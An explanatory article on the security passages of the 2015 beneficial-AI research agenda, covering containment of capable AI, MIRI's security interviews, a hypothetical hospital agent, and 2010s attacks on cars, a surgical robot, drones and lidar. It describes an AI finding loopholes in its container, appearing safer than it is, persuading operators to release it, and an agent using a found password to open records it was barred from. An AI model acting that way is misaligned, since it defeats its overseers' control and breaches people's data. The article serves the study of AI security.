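# AI security in the 2015 research priorities for beneficial AI: cyberattack, cyber defence and containment

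## What did the 2015 agenda say about security?

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* is a research agenda that Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted in January 2015 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from new technology. It lists examples of research, from labour economics to operating systems, that could help make artificial intelligence (AI) do what people want. Its entry on security, about 500 words long, covers protecting AI systems from tampering, using AI to defend other computers, and confining very capable AI systems that might themselves do harm.

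### Origin and versions

Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, and Dewey was then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The agenda grew out of a conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The programme, on the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) page, has sessions on economics, law and ethics, the route to human-level AI, and the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. It has no session on computer security, but "Containment problem?" is among the questions listed for the intelligence explosion session.

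Shortly after the conference the institute published an open letter with the agenda attached. The Future of Humanity Institute credited the same three people with the first draft of both. More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, when the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reported the news in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the count on the Future of Life Institute's page for the letter later reached 11,251. The signatures are weak evidence that the signatories agreed with anything in the security passages, because the letter is a few paragraphs long and mentions computer security only once, in a list of fields that the research would draw on. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the conference, was similarly unsure in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* how far the signatories meant to endorse research on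 losing control of advanced AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) also used the agenda as a guide to suitable research topics. It invited applications for about $6 million of the $10 million that Elon Musk had given the institute for research. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark warned that the agenda's examples were not exhaustive, so the absence of a topic does not mean that they had considered and rejected it.

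The January document is dated 23 January 2015. Its authors published a revised version in the winter 2015 issue of *AI Magazine*, again as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and a copy by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) appeared on the preprint server arXiv in February 2016. The security text hardly changed between versions. The magazine article omits the January document's quotation marks around "containers" and "within", but the 2016 copy includes them. The conclusion changed more noticeably, as the authors added a protest against people who had called the agenda "anti-AI".

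A much longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, contains most of the agenda's text and adds detailed questions under many of the headings. Its introduction credits Jim Babcock, Steve Greidinger, János Kramár, Richard Mallah and Tegmark with lists of further projects; Kramár and Mallah also gave major input to the agenda. The survey has no date. The Future of Life Institute's web page for it is from January 2016, but the call for proposals, which had a first deadline of 1 March 2015, already recommended the survey to applicants as the institute's most comprehensive list of questions.

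### The four headings

The agenda has a short-term part and a long-term part. The short-term part covers economics, law and ethics, and then computer science for robust AI. The computer science section has four headings, based on the ways a system can fail. The long-term part uses the same four headings, so each part has a passage on security.

| Heading | The problem | The authors' shorthand | An example from the long-term part |
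|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a system has certain formal properties | "Did I build the system right?" | Proofs about systems that modify themselves |
| Validity | Avoiding unwanted behaviour in a system that meets its formal requirements | "Did I build the right system?" | Learning human values |
| Security | Preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties" | None | Containers for AI systems |
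| Control | Keeping meaningful human control once a system is running | "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" | Systems that do not resist shutdown |

Security is the only heading in the agenda without its own question. The long survey adds one: "How can I prevent unauthorized access?"

The security passages rely on the distinction between verification and validity. A verification theorem has the form φ ⇒ ψ, meaning that if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ. A correct theorem can still fail to give people a system they want, because the assumptions may be false in the real world or the requirements may be the wrong ones. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark illustrated the second problem with a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible, which it can do by repeatedly dumping its dirt on the floor and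 cleaning it up again.

Rain on a camera lens may violate φ by accident, but security deals with attackers who violate it deliberately and can look for whichever assumption is easiest to break.

### Some vocabulary

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" assumes that readers know several security terms. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone can misuse. One of the paper's examples, the Heartbleed bug of 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. A visitor's computer could send the server a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. The server did not check the stated length. An *exploit* is an input or program that misuses such a flaw. For Heartbleed, it was a message of a few characters with a stated length of many thousands. The server filled the rest of its reply with whatever came next in its memory,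 which could include passwords. A *patch* is a change that removes the flaw. The Heartbleed patch made the server check that the stated length fitted the message.

A system's *attack surface* is all the points where an attacker can give it input or get output from it. An office printer's attack surface includes its network connection, its USB socket if it has one, and every document that someone sends to it.

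A *threat model* is a statement of who the attacker is, what they can do, and what needs protecting from them. A password may protect a hospital's patient records from strangers on the internet, but not from an employee who knows it and sells the records. Neither security passage in the agenda contains an explicit threat model, so the reader has to work out each time who is attacking whom.

*Formal verification* is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Engineers can test a lift's software on only some sequences of button presses, but with verification they can prove that the doors stay shut between floors for every possible sequence, assuming, for example, that the door sensor works. If somebody cuts the wire to the sensor, the proof is still valid, but its assumption no longer holds, so the doors may open between floors.

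### The short-term passage

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark opened the short-term passage by predicting that as AI systems take on more critical roles, they will make up a larger share of the surface open to cyberattack, and that attackers will probably use AI too. They did not develop either prediction or describe how an attack on an AI system might differ from an attack on any other program. The passage does not discuss inputs that fool a learned model whose code has no bugs.

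The 2015 agenda did develop the case for preventing ordinary bugs. It described robustness "at the low level", meaning in the hardware and basic software on which everything else runs, as closely tied to verification. Its example was SAFE, a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. SAFE aimed to build a computer whose hardware keeps a label, or metadata, with each piece of data and checks the labels against a set of rules as the program runs. One such rule could enforce memory safety, which means that a program may read only the memory that belongs to the data it is handling. On a machine with that rule, the oversized read in Heartbleed would have stopped at the end of the message. Another rule could provide fault isolation, which keeps a failure in one component from spreading to the rest.

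"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" said that designs like SAFE could "significantly reduce" vulnerabilities of the kind behind Heartbleed and the "Bash bug", another flaw of 2014. They could not eliminate every flaw, because a proof is only as strong as the assumptions behind its specification. Unlike Heartbleed, the Bash bug involved no stray read of memory. A widely used command program ran instructions that attackers had hidden in text it should have stored as plain data. Memory safety alone would not have helped, and a defender would have needed some other rule, such as a limit on what the command program could do. The paper also acknowledged that such machines are expensive, and suggested using them first in safety-critical applications, where the cost is easiest to justify.

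*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* suggested that, "at a higher level", machine learning might become more useful for three existing kinds of defence. The first was detecting intrusions, for which it cited Terran Lane's 2000 doctoral thesis on anomaly detection, in which a program learns what normal use of a computer looks like and flags departures from it. The second was analysing malicious software, for which it cited 2011 work by Konrad Rieck and colleagues. The third was detecting "potential exploits in other programs" by analysing their code. These would be vulnerabilities in the vocabulary used above, and the paper cited 2004 work by Yuriy Brun and Michael Ernst on finding hidden errors in code.

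The passage ends by calling it "not implausible" that cyberattacks between states and private actors would make near-future AI systems more likely to cause harm. It also says that AI systems, once networked together, would have to manage their trust in one another, and it includes reputation models in the relevant research. These models score each participant on its record, much as buyers rate sellers in an online market. The agenda cites a 2007 paper on wireless sensor networks. In such a network, a sensor whose readings keep disagreeing with those of its neighbours might gradually lose its influence on the result.

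### The long-term passage

The whole long-term part is based on the possibility that AI researchers will build systems that surpass human performance at most cognitive tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that few people could confidently call the probability of this negligible, though they did not claim it was likely. They argued that even a small probability justifies a modest investment, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

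"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" treats it as an open question whether progress in AI will make security easier or harder overall. Systems will grow more complex, and attacks that use AI "may be extremely effective". But AI tools for defenders, together with more reliable low-level software and hardware, may leave well-protected systems much less vulnerable than those of 2015. The paper leans slightly towards the defenders because the conflict seems to favour them "from a cryptographic perspective", but it gives no argument for this. Presumably the reason is that each extra binary digit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, while adding almost no work for the key's owner. That advantage may not extend from ciphers to the software around them. The Heartbleed bug, for example, could expose secret keys without anyone breaking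 a cipher.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* also said that very general and capable systems would pose "distinctive security problems". If researchers had not solved the problems of validity and control, it might be useful to build "containers" for AI systems that could behave badly in less controlled surroundings. Containment means running an AI system so that it can affect the world only through channels its operators have approved. The paper called for both theoretical and practical work on containment. It suggested that if a container for any AI system proved too difficult to build, engineers might do better to design a particular system and its container together, so that the system's known strengths and weaknesses could shape the container. Anomaly detectors and automatic checkers for exploits could also help. The paper cited only two works in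 support, a 2012 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" called this an "additional perspective" for computer security, meaning defence against attacks from "within" a system as well as from external actors. The passage implies a new threat model without stating it. In the short-term passage, the attacker is an outside person or program without authorized access. Here, the attacker may be the AI system itself, running on a computer where its operators have put it. The paper did not explain in what sense such a system would be one of the "unauthorized parties" in its definition of security.

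The short-term passage does not mention containment, even as a distant prospect. The closest idea elsewhere in the agenda is also in the long-term part, which lists, under control, "reliable and secure test-beds" for AI systems.

Containment takes up about 160 words of the agenda, just under a third of its text on security. In the *Survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* it takes up about three pages, with questions ranging from virtual machines to the psychology of the operators. The short-term passage appears in the survey word for word, with no added questions. The terms of the grants programme may explain part of this difference. DARPA was already supporting bug-resistant hardware, while the Future of Life Institute wanted to fund research that would otherwise go undone, often because of its long-term focus. The institute told applicants that a good candidate for its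 money would generally be a poor candidate for DARPA's.

The agenda treats containment as a fallback in case the problems of validity and control remain unsolved. The survey goes further and recommends such safeguards for any potential superintelligence during study and testing, even if both problems seem to have adequate solutions.

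## Why did three kinds of security work share one heading?

In *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark did not explain why protecting AI systems, defending other computers with AI and containing dangerous AI systems belonged under one heading. Their text contains some hints, as do the interviews about computer security conducted by Luke Muehlhauser, whom they thanked for feedback.

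### Computer security in AI safety before 2015

Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied how to make very capable AI systems safe. MIRI interviewed at least eight specialists in security or in "high-assurance" software, whose builders can give strong evidence that it works safely. The agenda cites work by six of them. Gerwin Klein's team had proved that seL4, a very small operating-system core, was correct, and Kathleen Fisher ran HACMS, a DARPA programme on attack-resistant vehicles. Johann Schumann of NASA, interviewed in Muehlhauser's *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* (2014), had co-written a book on neural networks. The other three are Allan Friedman, whom MIRI interviewed about cyberwar, and Greg Morrisett and Benjamin Pierce, who worked on SAFE.

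This overlap does not show that the interviews led to the security heading. Of this group's work, the agenda's security passages cite only the SAFE paper. The agenda cites the works by Klein, Fisher and Schumann under verification, and Friedman's book under privacy. Roger Schell and Jonathan Millen, the two interviewees who said the most about confining untrusted programs, are missing from the references.

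Muehlhauser asked Roger Schell and Kathleen Fisher whether anyone had ever prepared for a security problem a decade or two before it arrived. Schell, a retired US Air Force colonel and the founding deputy director of the National Security Agency's computer security centre, thought so. His main example in Muehlhauser's *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014) was military research on computers that held secrets while also serving people without clearance, which began before the "confinement problem" got its name in 1973. But he expected to find few others, partly because American executives are rewarded less the longer an investment takes to pay off. Fisher gave the related reason, in Muehlhauser's *Kathleen Fisher on High-Assurance Systems*, that researchers are not interested in securing a capability until somebody has shown it is possible, and that after that security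 costs money without earning a profit.

In August 2014 MIRI argued for early work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could pursue goals across a very wide range of situations. As a precedent, it cited research on covert channels, which are hidden ways for a program to leak information, for example by varying how long a task takes. According to MIRI, researchers had successfully studied these channels decades before anyone saw them used in a real attack.

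The interviews support the weaker claim that researchers started work on covert channels early. It is less clear that starting early helped. Millen, who had researched covert channels at the MITRE Corporation, told Muehlhauser that nobody may ever know when the first real attacks occurred, because theft leaves the original data in place and victims keep quiet. Schell said that even in the few cases he knew of, people had made little use of the early results when the problem arrived.

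In August 2015, after the agenda appeared, Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, was still looking for security research that might take decades and matter mainly for much more capable AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015).

### The case for one heading

All three kinds of work assume an opponent that can adapt. Morrisett remarked in Muehlhauser's *Greg Morrisett on Secure and Reliable Systems* that attackers will often look at the assumptions behind a proof and try to violate them. A malware writer can keep rewriting a program until a detector misses it. MIRI thought that a confined AGI might use its problem-solving ability to find loopholes in its restrictions, unless its designers got it to help regulate itself. It might also choose actions that make it look safer to its programmers than it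 is.

MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* recommended that safety researchers adopt the security expert Bruce Schneier's habit of asking how a thing could fail. One of his examples was SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's first idea was to paint it on somebody else's valuables and call the police. MIRI's own example was an AI system that only writes answers, choosing whichever one it predicts will achieve the user's goal. When a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the system replies that death is near and unavoidable, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, ending the disease at no cost.

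That system's failure belongs under validity because, like the robot vacuum cleaner in the agenda, the system met a badly chosen requirement. It did not attack anyone or evade any restriction. Thinking like an attacker is therefore useful well outside the security heading, so it cannot by itself explain why containment went there. The essay *AI safety mindset* adds that if everything goes right, an AI system should not be an adversary.

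Better software links the three more firmly, and it does appear in the agenda. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark mentioned anomaly detection and automatic searches for exploitable flaws twice, first for defending ordinary computers and then for containment. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* says a container should be "verifiably free of vulnerabilities itself". A flaw like Heartbleed in a container might let the AI system inside read memory that belongs to programs outside. A tool that helps a website's owner find such a flaw could also help someone building a container.

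In Muehlhauser's *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures* (2014), Pierce gave gut estimates, at Muehlhauser's request, of how much security improves with better software. If a well-engineered but unverified system scores 1, he would give a fully verified operating system 8 and a finished version of SAFE, with proofs for its core mechanisms and random tests for larger parts, about 4. He stopped at 8 because an attacker with a hair dryer and access to the processor could still violate a proof's assumption that the hardware works.

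To score higher, a system would also need to limit the damage after an assumption fails. The designers of SAFE therefore wanted very little code to have unlimited power over the machine, and they hoped to divide most of the rest into compartments with limited privileges. The same compartments could contain either a program that an outsider has taken over or an AI system that its owners never trusted.

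A container can also be seen as an ordinary security boundary that faces inward. It keeps a program in, much as a firewall keeps strangers out of a network, and both are barriers with a few guarded openings. The long survey presents limited input and output channels as a defence against both ordinary hacking and an AI system that talks its operators into releasing it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its notes to a podcast with the security specialist Nova DasSarma, describes a single barrier that would prevent an AI model "from breaking out, and criminals from breaking in".

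The comparison has a limit, and a test that Morrisett described for SAFE makes it clearer. A system has *non-interference* if everything an unauthorized person can observe stays the same whatever the secret is. A program that sent out a password backwards, or sent every other letter of it, would fail the test.

Non-interference is a sensible aim when protecting a password, but a useful container cannot achieve it. If the output were the same whatever the AI system computed, the operators would learn nothing from running it. Millen thought the test was stricter than necessary even for ordinary secrets, because leaking even a fraction of a bit fails it. He cared more about whether somebody could set up a recurring channel that leaked a large amount. Engineers can borrow the barrier from older security work, but they still have to decide how much the AI system may send through it.

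### Comparing the threat models

The table reconstructs the threat models that the agenda left unstated, using its examples and those in the long survey.

| | Protecting an AI system | Defending computers with AI | Containing an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | An outsider | An outsider, perhaps with AI tools | The AI system, perhaps with help from a person it has persuaded |
| What the defenders protect | The AI system's behaviour, code and data | Other computers and their data | Everything outside the container, including the operators' judgement |
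| Whom they trust | The AI system's owners, and the system itself until someone tampers with it | The AI tool and the people who act on its findings | The container's builders and, up to a point, its operators |
| What counts as success | The system does what its owners intend despite the attack | Defenders find and fix flaws, or stop intruders, before they do harm | The system affects the world only through approved channels |
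| Effect of greater AI capability | Mixed: the system may notice more tricks, but a successful trick can do more damage | Helps, unless attackers gain more from it | Mostly harms, because the system gets better at finding ways out |

The three kinds of work differ most in how far the defenders can trust the AI system. They rely on what it finds when it is guarding a network, but have to allow for false reports when it is being contained. Klein told Muehlhauser that engineers cannot verify the safety of a system whose behaviour is truly unexpected, and would have to deal with it more as they would a person than a machine.

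AI capability also creates a problem for a combined research programme. An AI system that is good at finding flaws in web servers will probably be good at finding flaws in containers. Progress in automated defence would therefore make containment harder, although the builders of a container could use the same tools to look for its flaws first.

### The definition and its contents

Only the protection of AI systems fits comfortably within the agenda's definition of security, preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties".

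AI for defence does not fit well because the four headings sort the ways an AI system can fail. A program that finds a flaw in a web server uses AI, but the server itself may not. The agenda's short-term passage on security begins with the claim that security research can make AI more robust. In defensive work, AI improves security instead, and other AI systems benefit only if they run on the computers it protects.

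Containment has the opposite problem. It involves an AI system, but the system's owners chose to run it and gave it a processor, memory and a way to answer them, so it is hard to see how it could be an unauthorized party. Millen's main rule for building secure systems was "don't let the enemy program your computer", and containment involves deliberately running a program that may be the enemy. Millen meant the computer that holds the owner's data, so running the AI in a container on a separate machine would follow at least part of the rule.

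The definition would work better if "unauthorized" described actions instead of parties. Security engineers already think this way. The military computers in Schell's example had users who were allowed on the machine but not to see all of its data. By analogy, a contained system would count as an attacker when it did something its operators had not permitted. This would also keep containment separate from validity, because the vacuum cleaner that keeps dumping its dirt has permission for everything it does.

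The word "intentional" is less of an obstacle. MIRI called an AGI deceptive if its planning algorithm identifies a human misconception as useful for its programmed goals, even if it has no human-like motive.

Other classifications have avoided the misfit by treating these kinds of work separately. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk used "AI security" for malicious use and "AI safety" for accidents in *Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2018). Avin put Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the agenda cites on containment, under accidents.

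### One hospital, three problems

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a program that can act without waiting for a person, to maintain its software. The agent is allowed to read error logs and suppliers' notices and to change the appointment system, but not to open patient records or alter the software in drug pumps.

An outsider could send the agent a fake notice from a supplier with an "urgent update" attached. If the agent installs it, the outsider gains a way into the appointment system. The agent might also find a flaw like Heartbleed in that system and patch it before anyone exploits it. Or the hospital might tell the agent to stop the overnight backups from failing, and the agent might find an administrator's password in an error log and use it to open the patient records causing the failure. In this last case, nobody has tricked the agent, and the code that checks the password has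 no bug.

Strict limits on what the agent can reach help in all of these situations. If the drug pumps accept changes only from a machine with no connection to the agent, they are safe from the fake update, a faulty patch and the agent's use of the password.

Klein described another defence, which keeps a log reliable. Engineers can put a small filter between the file system and every program except the one that keeps the log. The filter blocks requests to write to the log and lets the rest through, and it is simple enough to prove correct. The hospital would then have a record that the agent could not rewrite, whether or not an outsider was behind its actions.

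Klein and Fisher both recommended a "simplex architecture", in which a monitor watches a complicated controller and hands over to a simple one if the complicated one seems about to leave a safe range. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but not the complicated one. Klein said the method could deal with "a fault, a security attack, or simply a defect", for example by having a drone fly home. He acknowledged that it does not work for everything. A simple controller at the hospital could restore yesterday's appointment software, but it could not recall a patient record that the agent had already sent to somebody.

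These defences work in both cases because they restrict what the agent does, and a tricked agent may do the same things as one that misbehaves by itself. Checks on what the agent receives are less general. For example, SAFE's labels could show who might have influenced the data, so the hospital could refuse an update from an unknown sender. The same check would not stop the agent from using the password, which came from the hospital's own log. A different label, marking patient records as secret, could still prevent the agent from sending them out.

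Patching carries over only in part. It removes the flaw in the appointment system and might remove others that a misbehaving agent could use. But it doesn't address the fake notice, which works by persuading the agent, or the password, which works as its designers intended.

Some measures that help with one problem make another worse. The agent needs to read source code to find flaws, but the long survey lists an AI system's access to the code of its own container and alarms as a risk, because the system might discover how to get around them. The hospital could let the agent inspect the appointment system's code but not the monitor's, though someone else would then have to look for flaws in the monitor. The survey also suggests requiring more than one authorized person for certain critical decisions. If two people had to approve every software change and every use of a new password, they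 might stop both the fake update and the agent's entry into the patient records. But the appointment system would stay open to attack while the agent's patch waited for a second approval.

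## How were cars, drones and robots attacked in the 2010s?

Researchers had already taken control of several cars and a drone by the time the 2015 agenda predicted that AI systems would become a bigger target for cyberattacks. Some of these attacks came through software and networks, much like attacks on office computers. In others, the attacker sent a false signal to a sensor, which can work even if the machine's code has no flaw.

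### The network inside a car

A modern car has dozens of small computers, each running something like the brakes, the door locks or the radio. They exchange messages over shared wires called the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. CAN is a broadcast network, as an explainer in the computing magazine ;login: (2015) pointed out, so every computer on the wires can receive every message. A message has a number showing what it is about, such as engine speed, and a few bytes of data, but nothing to prove who sent it. If the radio sends a message that normally comes from the parking system, the steering has no direct way to tell that it came from the radio.

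This was a reasonable design as long as every computer on the bus came from the carmaker and nobody else could reach the bus. In 2010 Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego plugged a laptop into a car's bus and found they could stop the engine and apply or release individual brakes, whatever the driver did. Critics replied that somebody with that much access could simply cut the brake lines.

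A year later, much of the same team addressed this objection in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues looked for ways to attack a mid-priced sedan without getting inside it themselves. They succeeded through the CD player, the diagnostic device that mechanics plug into the car, the Bluetooth link for hands-free calls and the built-in mobile phone connection. In one of the CD attacks, a doctored song played normally on a PC but made the car's player send the researchers' messages over the bus. They could carry out the phone attack by dialling the car from an office telephone and playing a recording from an iPod. Each method gave them complete control of the car's computers.

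An attacker could reach the brakes through the CD player because a few of the car's computers were connected to two of its buses and could pass messages between them. People in the industry told the researchers that carmakers often kept the buses apart for bandwidth or ease of integration, rather than for security as the researchers had assumed.

To see what a criminal might gain, the team remotely unlocked the car, started the engine and released the gear lever for an accomplice at the wheel, who drove only forward and backward because the team did not want to break the steering lock. The team also streamed conversations from the cabin over the internet, and used a single command to sound a chime in two cars more than 1,000 miles apart.

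All of this was done on one car model, after a lot of work on dismantled parts, and Checkoway and colleagues knew of no real attack on a car. Some of their methods were also slow. In one, the attacker had to stay near the car while a laptop guessed its Bluetooth PIN, which took 15 minutes on one attempt and more than 12 hours on two others.

The researchers found virtually all the flaws at the boundaries between code written by different organisations, and this pattern probably matters more than any single attack. Carmakers bought finished components and often did not have the source code. Each supplier could test its own part against a specification, but it was hard for anyone to check the assumptions built into one part about another. In the phone attack, for example, the modem software was sound but the code connecting it to the rest of the system was flawed, so a correct proof about the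 modem alone would not have prevented the attack.

### The Jeep recall

Carmakers continued to dismiss attacks that started with a cable inside the car. After one such demonstration on a Ford and a Toyota, Toyota said its focus was on preventing attacks by wireless devices outside the vehicle. The two researchers therefore tried again from a distance. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes how they compared the network designs of many vehicles and chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. It fitted their budget and had many wireless connections, computer-controlled steering and brakes, and a radio wired to both of its main data buses.

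The Jeep's radio was connected to Sprint's mobile network and had an open port (a numbered entry point for network traffic) that accepted commands without checking who sent them. Valasek and Miller could reach it from anywhere in the United States. Controlling the radio did not let them send messages on the bus, because a separate chip handled those. They replaced that chip's software with a modified version that let them send any messages they liked.

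The other computers did not act on every command. Most ignored diagnostic commands, which mechanics use, if the car was going faster than about 5 to 10 miles per hour, so Valasek and Miller could disable the brakes or take over the steering only below that speed. The Jeep also handled contradictory messages better than some cars. When a Toyota Prius received forged messages to brake along with real messages not to, it followed whichever arrived more often. In that situation, the Jeep switched off its collision prevention. Its steering had a similar safeguard, so the researchers had to silence the real parking computer before they could impersonate it.

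Even with these limits, the researchers cut the Jeep's transmission and later its brakes on a test drive for the magazine *Wired*, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

Valasek and Miller first warned Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014. The company released a patch on 16 July 2015, five days before the *Wired* article. Within days of the article, Sprint blocked the port and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Sprint's change protected cars from long-range attacks without their owners doing anything, but installing the patch required a USB stick or a trip to a dealer. The figures in Chrysler's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) imply that about a quarter of the recalled vehicles still lacked the patch in April 2016. By July 2017 that share had fallen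 to just over 1%.

Chrysler never accepted that its vehicles had a defect in the legal sense. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) describes the recall as a way to protect customers and says exploiting the flaws took long work, expert knowledge and physical access to a vehicle. Valasek and Miller wrote that the attack needed no physical interaction. Both statements can be true, because the researchers needed a Jeep of their own to study but did not need to touch anyone else's. The need for physical access does little to protect other owners, since an attacker who buys one car can then attack many of the same design.

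The US road-safety regulator found no confirmed hacking in the records it reviewed. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) covers 30 reports of thefts or malfunctions that owners blamed on hackers, 26 of which came in after the *Wired* article. Most involved systems like the radio, navigation or air conditioning. An attack on the brakes would be hard to miss, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that such attacks were rare or absent. It is weaker evidence about eavesdropping, because drivers would have nothing to report.

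### A surgical robot

Surgeons may one day use remote-controlled robots to treat patients in disaster areas, over whatever network is available. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, attacked the Raven II, a research robot of this type. Twenty engineering students used the robot's two arms to move rubber blocks across a pegboard, a simplified version of a standard test for surgeons. Another computer on the same network interfered with their commands.

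Irregular delays of less than a second badly disrupted the work. The three students whose times the paper lists took 46 seconds on average without delays and just over five minutes with them. Students coped better when the attacking computer altered their commands. They adjusted within about a second and a half even when the movements of both arms were reversed, though random combinations of changes made them drop blocks.

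The researchers could also shut the operator out completely with a single forged message. The Raven accepted commands from any computer on the network and ignored any that seemed out of date. The forged message made the operator's real commands look old, so the Raven ignored them.

Attackers could also exploit the robot's emergency stop, which protected the patient and the people nearby by halting the arms whenever a command would move them too fast or outside a safe area. By repeatedly sending dangerous commands, an attacker could keep the robot stopped and make surgery impossible. The agenda's headings of control and security were hard to separate here, because the attack used a safety feature to interrupt the operation.

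Encrypting the traffic and checking its source would have blocked many of these attacks. Bonaci and colleagues found that encryption used about 3 megabytes of memory and put no noticeable extra load on the processor. These measures would not stop somebody from delaying or dropping messages, though, and the researchers doubted that a robot could always encrypt its video fast enough. The Raven accepted commands from anyone, which they thought was almost certainly an oversight in a research machine, so the results don't show how easily someone could attack a robot in a hospital.

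### False signals

The Raven could have checked a signature on each command, but a sensor that measures light or sound has no signature to check. An attacker may therefore be able to change what the machine measures without tampering with its software.

Satellite navigation is an intermediate case, because satellites can sign their signals but civilian GPS satellites did not at the time. Civilian GPS was unencrypted and had no authentication, according to Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, so an attacker could replace the real signal with a fake one, which is called *spoofing*.

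In June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, a University of Texas team tried spoofing on an $80,000 unmanned helicopter at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, reported that they used the aircraft as sold. It hovered at about 60 feet, 620 metres from their transmitter. The false signals closely matched the real ones at first and were only slightly stronger, so the receiver switched to them without any obvious sign of trouble. The team then changed the signals so that the drone appeared to be rising, and its autopilot flew it down towards the ground. A safety pilot stood by to prevent a crash.

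The drone measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the GPS height. But its autopilot combined the altimeter's readings with the vertical speed from GPS, and the false speed was enough to make its height estimate wrong. A second sensor is much more useful if the system compares its readings with the first sensor's and treats a large disagreement as a warning.

Shepard and colleagues controlled the drone only briefly. They wrote that making a drone crash was not difficult, but that to steer it precisely, an attacker would need to know its true position at every moment and predict how the autopilot would respond. They estimated that more than 100 university researchers could each build a similar spoofer with a year's work. Proposals at the time to sign civilian signals would have left five minutes between checks, a quarter of this drone's maximum flight time. Europe's Galileo satellites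 began an operational service that signs navigation data in 2025, but it helps only receivers that check the signatures.

Sound can disrupt a drone's gyroscope, the sensor that measures how fast the drone is turning. The gyroscopes in small drones contain a tiny vibrating structure. Sound at the right pitch can shake it so that the sensor reports turns that are not happening, which the flight controller then tries to correct. In 2015 Yunmok Son and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST tested 15 gyroscope models and found that seven were vulnerable. They then played the sound to two drones in flight. One crashed in all 20 trials, but the other kept flying. The speaker was mounted on the drone, so the experiment tested the sensor's weakness more than a practical weapon.

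Self-driving cars added new targets, especially lidar, which measures distance by sending out pulses of laser light and timing their echoes. The light has to travel to the object and back, so the distance is

d = ct / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, and t is the delay between pulse and echo. For an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds, or 0.0000002 seconds, the light has travelled 60 metres and the lidar reports an object 30 metres away.

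Suppose an attacker is standing 10 metres from the car. A pulse takes about 33 nanoseconds to reach them. If they wait another 133 nanoseconds before sending a pulse back, it reaches the car about 200 nanoseconds after the original left, and an object appears to be 30 metres away. Waiting 10 nanoseconds longer would make the object appear 1.5 metres farther away.

An attacker who only responds to pulses they receive cannot make an object appear closer to the car than they are. To make one appear 5 metres from the car, they would have to send the false echo at the same moment as the lidar sends its pulse, before that pulse reaches them. They would need to predict when the lidar will fire, which is possible if it fires at regular intervals.

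Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, tried such attacks in 2015 on a commercial lidar and a driver-assistance camera. They made the lidar report points where there was nothing, and they blinded the camera with bright light. They tested only the sensors, not how a moving car would react. The false points were all farther from the lidar than the attacker was, but by 2017 other researchers had produced points that were nearer than the attacker.

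In 2016 another team went further and attacked the ultrasonic parking sensors, radar and cameras that a Tesla Model S used for driver assistance. Ultrasound could hide an obstacle from the parking sensors or make them report one that did not exist. Radio interference made an object in front of the car disappear from its display, although this required expensive laboratory equipment and a stationary car. These experiments showed that false signals could affect how a real car behaved, but they did not show that the attacks would work on a car at speed on a busy road.

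### How much of this involved AI?

These systems made very little use of learned models. A human drove the 2011 sedan, and a human operator controlled the Raven robot. The drone flew itself, but its autopilot used a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements that does not need a learned model.

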